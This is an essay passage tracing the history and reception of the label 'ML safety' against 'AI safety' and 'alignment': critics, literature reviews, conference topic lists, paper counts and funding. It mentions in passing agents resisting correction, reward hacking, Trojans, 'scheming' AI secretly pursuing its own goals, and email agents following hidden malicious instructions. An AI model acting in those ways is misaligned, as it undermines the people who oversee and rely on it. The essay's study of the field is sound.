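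Two years earlier, a Tesla driver had died in Florida when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Safety researchers had studied how to build a system that a person can always interrupt. This driver could have interrupted Autopilot, but he had come to rely on it and did not react. Investigators listed overreliance on automation as one of the causes.

In both cases a safety mechanism existed and people did not use it. Raji and Dobbe concluded that AI safety researchers focused too much on what a developer controls, such as the reward and the training conditions, and too little on managers, users and bystanders. They also wanted people outside the company to have a say in what counts as safe. Dobbe has a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley and now teaches at Delft. Five years after their paper, he made a similar complaint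 in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, his response to an international report on AI safety.

This criticism applies only partly to the ML safety program. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed poor safety culture among the systemic hazards, and the course taught students how other industries analyze accidents. But the organizers accepted only research that included a machine-learning experiment. That rule excluded most methods for studying the problem Raji and Dobbe described, such as interviewing Uber's managers to explain the Tempe crash. In practice, work on systemic safety mostly meant building software for tasks such as catching hackers or forecasting events.

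None of these engineers seems to have accused the organizers of borrowing authority. The oil and gas engineer who reviewed the course disliked how it used two of the profession's standard tools, the bow-tie diagram and the STAMP accident model, but that is a complaint about skill. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the organizers some support. They classify anomaly detection, Trojan detection and calibration as real examples of safety engineering because all three estimate or improve the reliability of part of an AI system.

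They also name Hendrycks in a long footnote on writers who connect AI safety with safety engineering. The same footnote lists Dobbe, Raji, and Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on hazard analysis for AI systems. This places the organizers in respectable company, but it doesn't show what Khlaaf thinks of their work.

### Critics and scholars of the field

Critics in AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as discrimination and surveillance, tend to look at who backs a program. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in face recognition, said that her interest was mainly in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". The discussion also traced connections between Nick Bostrom, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting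 the far future is a leading moral priority. A reader who begins with these connections may well see the name "ML safety" as a technical cover for that movement. The funding gives this reading some support. According to Fortune (2022), the FTX Future Fund, which paid for ML Safety Scholars, had pledged $160 million to causes that included a good deal of AI safety research, with some of the money going to prizes at conferences such as NeurIPS. Fortune called the split between AI safety and AI ethics "increasingly entrenched and bitter", and added that most prominent safety researchers were white men, while AI ethics probably had more women and people of color than other areas of AI research. Critics can reasonably ask whether such money drew attention away from people whom AI already harms. But a donor's beliefs do not determine whether a Trojan detector works, and the organizers stated their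 concern about extinction in the workshop's call for papers.

Scholars have reached opposite conclusions about what "AI safety" means, partly because they looked in different places. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied what they call an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote their finding that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Ahmed and colleagues described four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Hendrycks and his colleagues were active in at least three of these in 2022. On this account, ML safety looks like another product of the same community, despite its different name.

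Ahmed and colleagues chose to study people influenced by effective altruism and longtermism, so it is not surprising that those people cared about catastrophe. The engineers at the SafeAI workshop in Honolulu also called their subject AI safety, but a study of them would have found different concerns.

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed citations from 11 influential papers. After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the citations, and they narrowed these to 383 by reading them. They kept only papers that gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation and offered something useful beyond one narrow application.

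They sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. From most to least common, the eight kinds were:

1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring
3. misspecified systems, which do not do what their users require
4. lack of control over what a system does
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behavior, such as an agent resisting correction

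The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary technological safety and disputed the idea that anyone who works on it must take existential threats seriously.

The review acknowledges that it left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people concerned about extinction do much of their writing. Its search terms can also pick up work by researchers who may not think of it as AI safety, such as a statistician who makes a classifier robust to noisy labels and so turns up in a search for "robust". The review is good evidence that a large amount of research would fit a broad definition of AI safety, but weaker evidence of what people mean by the name.

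Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also classified papers by topic, which can hide why researchers wrote them. For the largest group, noise and outliers, they gave two much-cited papers as examples, one on detecting unfamiliar inputs and one on corrupted images. Neither seems to have anything to do with extinction, but Hendrycks co-wrote both and later organized the best-known public warning about extinction from AI. He was also the lead author of one of the 11 papers from which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh began following citations.

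Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued that equating safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from other angles, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt predictions of existential risk against safety measures in general. Hendrycks had left existential risk implicit in 2021 for reasons like the first and third. Kasirzadeh came even closer to his thinking in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), where she wrote that visible short-term benefits "can legitimize and sustain long-term existential risk investments". She and Hendrycks could agree about how to present the field while disagreeing about which risks matter most.

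Kasirzadeh also answered the objection that fixes for today's systems will not work on a superintelligence. She pointed out that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules over decades of learning from failures, though she granted that AI presents "fundamentally different challenges". Her answer is a good one for any risk that leaves survivors to learn from it. But people who fear extinction think they may not get a second attempt, so for them the comparison leaves out the main difficulty.

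Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, does not share Krueger's view that newcomers diluted a narrow subject. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, she said that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had defined the subject first, and had always defined it broadly. She thinks the British institute later tried to narrow it to technical issues about future systems. Krueger and Nelson may each be right about a different group of people, since work on harmful software and the phrase "AI safety" have separate histories.

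The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini are unusual in having interpreted the organizers' own definition of "ML safety". In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues defined it as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini took this emphasis as a sign that the group put catastrophes first, and added in a footnote that "long-tail" was roughly synonymous with "catastrophic".

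That is probably a little too strong. Long-tail events are rare, but some of the paper's examples, such as an unusual stop sign, don't threaten civilization. Still, Harding and Kirk-Giannini understood the authors' priorities correctly from a definition that doesn't mention extinction. By 2025 they would have had plenty of other clues, including a 2023 paper by Hendrycks on catastrophic risks, which they also cite. A reader in 2021 would have had to read much more carefully to notice those priorities.

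They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They distinguish the concept people say they use from the one that guides them, and argue that many researchers would accept this broad definition if asked but still treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. The 2021 paper is a fair example, since it expressed support for such work but left it out of its scope.

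Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition by whether it explains what typical safety projects have in common and whether using it would help reduce harm. They think the second test matters because a field's boundaries affect which projects get priority and which experts governments consult. Their definition leaves out a good deal, such as questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI and justice for people it has already harmed, so it would be wrong to object that it includes everything.

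"ML safety" does fairly well on the first test, since its four areas all concern ways of reducing harm. It does less well on the second. Hendrycks and his co-authors had practical reasons to limit their paper, since nobody can survey everything and researchers in fairness and privacy already had their own conferences. But a government official looking for an expert on machine learning safety could easily take the name literally, consult only the people who use it, and never hear from anyone who studies discrimination.

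## Whether the name brought acceptance

If the name "ML safety" helped the subject win academic standing, people outside the program should have adopted the name for their own work. There should also have been more safety papers at the main conferences, more university posts and public grants, and more open discussion of existential risk among machine-learning researchers. These other changes could have happened under any name, so they are weaker evidence that this one helped.

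### Who else used the name

Some people outside the program did use the name. Trustworthy ML Resources' conference guide, *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), lists a social event called "ML Safety" that David Krueger ran with Orpheus Lummis. Krueger had co-written the main document on existential safety, so he evidently thought "ML safety" was a better title than "existential safety" for an informal gathering of machine-learning researchers. But he was already worried about extinction, so he didn't need persuading.

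Nobody seems to have published a count of how often papers use "ML safety", "AI safety" and "alignment". Searching for the words alone would give misleading counts, so someone would have to read a sample of the papers. Biologists align protein sequences, computer-vision researchers align images with captions, and an author who writes "machine learning safety" may be a safety engineer with no connection to Hendrycks.

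Later writers mostly called the whole field "AI safety". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its history from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* without citing *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They did consult Hendrycks's later textbook when compiling keywords to find safety papers, so he helped define the field for them, but as an author on AI safety.

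*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent harm, including company procedures and regulation, and "alignment" for a technical problem within it. The program draws much the same distinction between "ML safety" and "alignment".

ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) is a training program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its name combines "ML" with "alignment", which Hendrycks and his colleagues had made one of four areas of ML safety. The name has not kept students away. According to Transformer, applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

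### Safety in the conference topic lists

The three largest machine-learning conferences publish a list of topics with each call for papers. If the program had made "ML safety" a recognized subfield, the name might have appeared on those lists.

| Conference | 2021 | 2022 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | "AI safety", under social aspects | "AI safety" in 2022, plain "safety" by 2025 | No mention of safety |
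| ICML | No mention of safety | "Safety" from 2025, under trustworthy machine learning | "Safety", same heading |
| ICLR | "Safety", under societal considerations | "Safety" | "Safety" |

None of these lists used "ML safety". The apparent decline at NeurIPS is probably weak evidence of what the conference thought of the subject. In 2022, NeurIPS still put "AI safety" first among its examples of social aspects. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* (2025) put "safety" fifth out of six, but that list is nearly alphabetical. *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) gives no examples under "Socio-technical aspects of AI", so fairness and privacy disappeared along with safety.

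ICML (2021) had a heading for trustworthy machine learning, with accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness as examples. ICML used the same five examples in 2024, then replaced accountability with interpretability and safety in 2025. ICML (2026) kept both additions. Trustworthiness is a property of a model, so this heading is a better fit than "social aspects" for a researcher who makes classifiers harder to fool. ICML came closer than the other two conferences to treating safety as the organizers did, but it listed robustness next to safety, while in the ML safety program robustness is a part of safety.

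ICML made this change more than three years after *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and two years after ChatGPT, so it is hard to credit the name. There was nothing for the name to change at the third conference, ICLR, which already listed "fairness, safety, privacy" in 2021 and has used the same three words since.

### How much safety research the conferences publish

Hendrycks wanted more than 30 percent of machine-learning research to relate to safety, up from the 2 percent he had counted at NeurIPS in 2021. Roytburg and Miller's study gives a rough idea of progress since then. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove false matches, which left 6,442 papers.

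Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched keywords of both kinds. Safety papers therefore made up between 2.8 and 3.4 percent of everything the conferences published in those years. The study charts growth over the period, so the share was probably higher in the latest years, though the conferences were growing quickly too. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2021. The share was still far below 30 percent.

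These figures depend on what each study counts as safety. The first two groups of keywords in Roytburg and Miller concern loss of control and misaligned goals, so a paper on reward hacking would easily qualify, but one on a better anomaly detector for medical scanners might not. The tally that put safety at 0.7 percent in 2021 instead used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at the three big conferences since 2019 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. One class was AI safety, and another covered truthfulness, reliability and explanation. Much of the program's own work, such as calibration, would probably fall into the latter class. People who count safety papers have not generally accepted the organizers' view that such research belongs under safety.

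Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They drew a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. They also found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each side, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random over the same network.

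Their other results make the divide look less severe. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had keywords from both lists somewhere in their papers. They also stress that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels. Most of that dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network as a whole, and would exist even if safety and ethics researchers mixed freely.

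There is no sign that the name "ML safety" brought the two camps closer. It could have, since it had covered fairness and privacy at the SafeML workshop, but Hendrycks and his co-authors used it more narrowly, which made that unlikely.

There is less evidence on posts and grants. The National Science Foundation's $10.9 million for safe learning-enabled systems was a gain, but Transformer reports that federal agencies still have limited interest in alignment research, and that most organizations in the field depend on donors who worry about transformative AI. Student demand has changed much more. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said academics used to view safety with the suspicion one feels toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls it a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students for it.

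### The organizers' own later names

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on AI, released in May 2023, used the word "extinction". Hendrycks had avoided that word twenty months earlier in a paper for machine-learning researchers, but now he was asking the most famous of them to publicly sign a statement containing it. Hundreds of academics signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

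Hendrycks's textbook followed a year later. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) covers economics, international treaties and collective action problems as well as adversarial attacks and proxy gaming. The book's website describes AI safety as "more than just a machine learning problem". A shorter, more recent version, a free course on Coursera, is titled "Introduction to AI Safety".

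There are two good explanations for the change of name, and they are hard to separate. One is that the content had changed. "ML safety" would have been a poor title for a book with chapters on governance, because the organizers had always tied that name to experiments with machine learning. The other is that "AI safety" had gained standing. By 2024 Britain and the United States both had government institutes with "AI Safety" in their names, so authors who had once avoided the phrase for fear of putting readers off no longer had much reason to.

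*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, also from 2024, offers a little evidence. The paper, by Hendrycks and eleven colleagues, examines whether benchmarks that are supposed to measure safety really measure general capability instead. It applies the old rule about capabilities externalities in an experimental study for machine-learning researchers. In 2021 and 2022 the organizers had mostly used "ML safety" for research of this kind and "AI safety" for the institution. By 2024 they no longer kept to that pattern, and the paper's content doesn't explain the wider name.

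The organizers were still using the older name in 2025 for the ML Safety Newsletter, which is written for technical readers. The Center writes a separate AI Safety Newsletter for everyone else. It is less clear whether the ML Safety Newsletter and the original course are still active in 2026. The organizers seem to prefer "AI safety" for new projects.

### "Alignment", "safety" and "security" since 2023

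"Alignment" gained more standing than any other word in the group. Krueger's colleague who disowned the "crazy safety stuff" was using it as the respectable alternative, though in 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside had called "value alignment" toxic. Authors could submit papers to ICLR 2026 under the subject area "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". At the same conference, the organizers of a workshop on agents that keep learning after release listed alignment with reinforcement learning and large language models among the fields they wanted to bring together (ICLR, 2026).

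The ICLR subject area also shows why counting papers in such categories is a poor way to measure alignment research. One paper in it proposes a way for several organizations to train a model together without sharing their private data, which is useful work on privacy but not alignment.

Alignment researchers have also become prominent enough to attract criticism at a main conference. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) lists an ICML position paper by S. Ball and P. Hackemann titled "The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit". In 2021, critics usually complained that alignment researchers were worrying about science fiction. Ball and Hackemann assume that alignment methods work well enough for governments or companies to misuse them.

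"Safety" was well received among researchers for a time. ICML described its invited speakers for 2026 as working on "AI safety and ethics", among other subjects. The AI4GOOD workshop's *ICML 2026 Workshop* (2026) lists AI safety as one of the communities the organizers hoped to attract.

The word "safety" was unpopular among politicians. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US government renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Members of the Trump administration and some technology investors had come to treat "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing politics, partly because early efforts to make language models safe had focused on racial and gender bias.

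By 2025 the word "safety" carried a different stigma, one that Hendrycks and his co-authors could hardly have predicted in 2021. They had left bias out of ML safety, and the stigma that worried them then came from robots and superintelligence. Meanwhile, nearly every company had come to want "AI", the word they had dropped, in its advertisements. A name chosen for one audience may not suit another a few years later, which is a reason not to expect too much of any name.

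Researchers have started to adjust to the new vocabulary. ICML (2026) announced a second workshop called "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond", along with others on trustworthy models and technical AI governance. "Security" has a technical meaning for these researchers, since an agent that reads email can follow malicious instructions hidden in a message. They may have chosen the word for that reason and not because governments had chosen it.

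### Other reasons for acceptance

The ML Safety social at NeurIPS was listed for 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the organizers' workshop took place nine days later. The program therefore had only fourteen months to change minds before machine-learning researchers and everyone else began to see for themselves what language models could do.

After ChatGPT's release, researchers had two reasons to take safety seriously that were unrelated to the field's name. Many of the people Gates interviewed in early 2022 had dismissed the arguments because they thought AGI was very distant or impossible, and ChatGPT made that view harder to hold. The product also depended on alignment methods, so a student who worked on them could now expect a job. OpenAI had used such methods to train the model, with human ratings, to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

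Hinton and Bengio then warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Both had won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks, and Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Researchers who had dismissed extinction as a worry of people on internet forums could not easily dismiss their warnings the same way. This fits the earlier studies, in which researchers were more willing to listen to a speaker who understood their field. Bengio went on to lead the *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments, which uses the phrase "AI Safety" that the 2021 paper avoided.

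According to Transformer, the median technical employee at OpenAI earns roughly five times the average computer science doctoral stipend. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024.

Money and student demand helped spread the label "mechanistic interpretability," which AI safety researchers gave to their attempts to work out what happens inside a neural network. Specialists in language processing had studied similar questions for years and resented newcomers who reinvented their methods, but some adopted the name anyway. Saphra and a co-author, Sarah Wiegreffe, explained in 2024 that students need advisors and funders need people to fund, and added, "There is free pizza." Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for this research "misguided" and blamed it on the leaders of Anthropic and on grantmakers.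 If he is right, a subject can become fashionable because of who pays for it, and that would apply to ML safety as well.

The organizers deserve some credit for what happened in 2023. They wrote the statement on extinction and collected the signatures, which gave cautious academics evidence that their most eminent colleagues shared the concern. But they did this as the Center for AI Safety, so the name "ML safety" played no part in their largest contribution to the open discussion of existential risk.

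### How to isolate the effect of the name

With so many causes acting at once, a rise in safety papers after 2021 cannot show that the name helped. A common way to deal with this problem is to compare two trends. Let P be the share of conference papers on topics that the program promoted, such as Trojan detection, and let C be the share on similar topics that it ignored. The estimated effect is then

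(P after − P before) − (C after − C before)

Suppose the promoted topics rose from 1.0 to 1.6 percent of papers and the others from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. ChatGPT and Hinton might account for the 0.3 points that both groups gained, which leaves another 0.3 points to attribute to the program. The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and ChatGPT plainly did more to encourage research on language models than on images. Papers written before December 2022 would be safer evidence, but there are few of them. The NeurIPS 2022 deadline was 19 May, less than eight months after the first version of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

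Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure the effect of the whole program, including its prizes, course and workshop. Isolating the effect of the name would require offering the same program under two names.

Course organizers could test the effect of the name through their advertising. They could invite half of the students on a mailing list to study "ML safety" and send the other half an otherwise identical invitation to study "AI safety". If about 5 percent normally applied, and the better name raised this to 7 percent, the organizers would need roughly 2,200 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a field in which a single conference attracts many thousands of people. The experiment would have been much more useful in 2021, because the standing of both names has changed since then.

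Two rough comparisons suggest that researchers respond to the topic and the funding, and that the label makes little difference. The workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" attracted 29 papers in 2016, and SafeML, which had similar aims, attracted 35 in 2019. The National Science Foundation's 2023 program used much of the ML safety agenda and some of the same donors' money under the name "learning-enabled systems", and it still attracted enough proposals worth funding. But neither comparison holds everything else equal, and the field of machine learning grew enormously between 2016 and 2019.

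### Safety research outside the universities

Transformer argues that academics have become friendlier to safety research, but that many safety researchers have stopped trying to join them. They work at AI companies and nonprofits, publish on preprint servers or internet forums, and often share friends, offices and funders. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the outlet belongs to the circle it criticizes, which if anything makes its criticism more credible.

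Marius Hobbhahn, who as a doctoral student talked to more than a hundred academics about AI safety, now runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. He thinks conferences are too slow. He told Transformer that even the quickest take about three months, and he estimates that as much changes at the frontier of AI in that time as in three years elsewhere. In 2023, Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that nobody wanted to write them.

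No name could overcome these reasons. Hendrycks and his colleagues had designed their program to get safety research past skeptical reviewers, but these researchers do not submit their work for review. Many academics also feel that they cannot study the most advanced models without working for the companies that own them, and those companies restrict what their employees publish. A former OpenAI researcher described an "enormous apparatus" of lawyers and communications staff who searched papers for anything unflattering.

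The drawback, according to Transformer, is that a small group of like-minded people decides which ideas get attention. It quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI, meaning systems that secretly pursue their own goals, to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted the animals to talk and tended to see language in ambiguous gestures. People who already fear rogue AI may likewise see scheming in ambiguous text. Outside reviewers could help catch this, but peer review in machine learning has its own problems, and ICML has had to tell reviewers not to hand their work over to chatbots.

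Navaie agrees that safety research needs more outside checking but doubts that machine learning's customs would provide it. In most of the field, a system that works 99.9 percent of the time is excellent, but when a system might cause a catastrophe, the remaining 0.1 percent is what matters. Aviation engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. On the scale that Hendrycks and Mazeika used, that is nine nines, while 99.9 percent is three. Navaie offers this as an analogy, not a target, because nobody has the data to calculate such a figure for AI.

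Navaie also read ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With a sample of ten, the true proportion of papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28 percent. Only one person coded the papers, and there was no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, which may not do any better. Hendrycks and Woodside had hoped that safety research would improve if it followed the rules of the machine-learning conferences. If Navaie is right, those rules are too lenient, and a safety paper could pass review at NeurIPS without anyone having checked its central claim.
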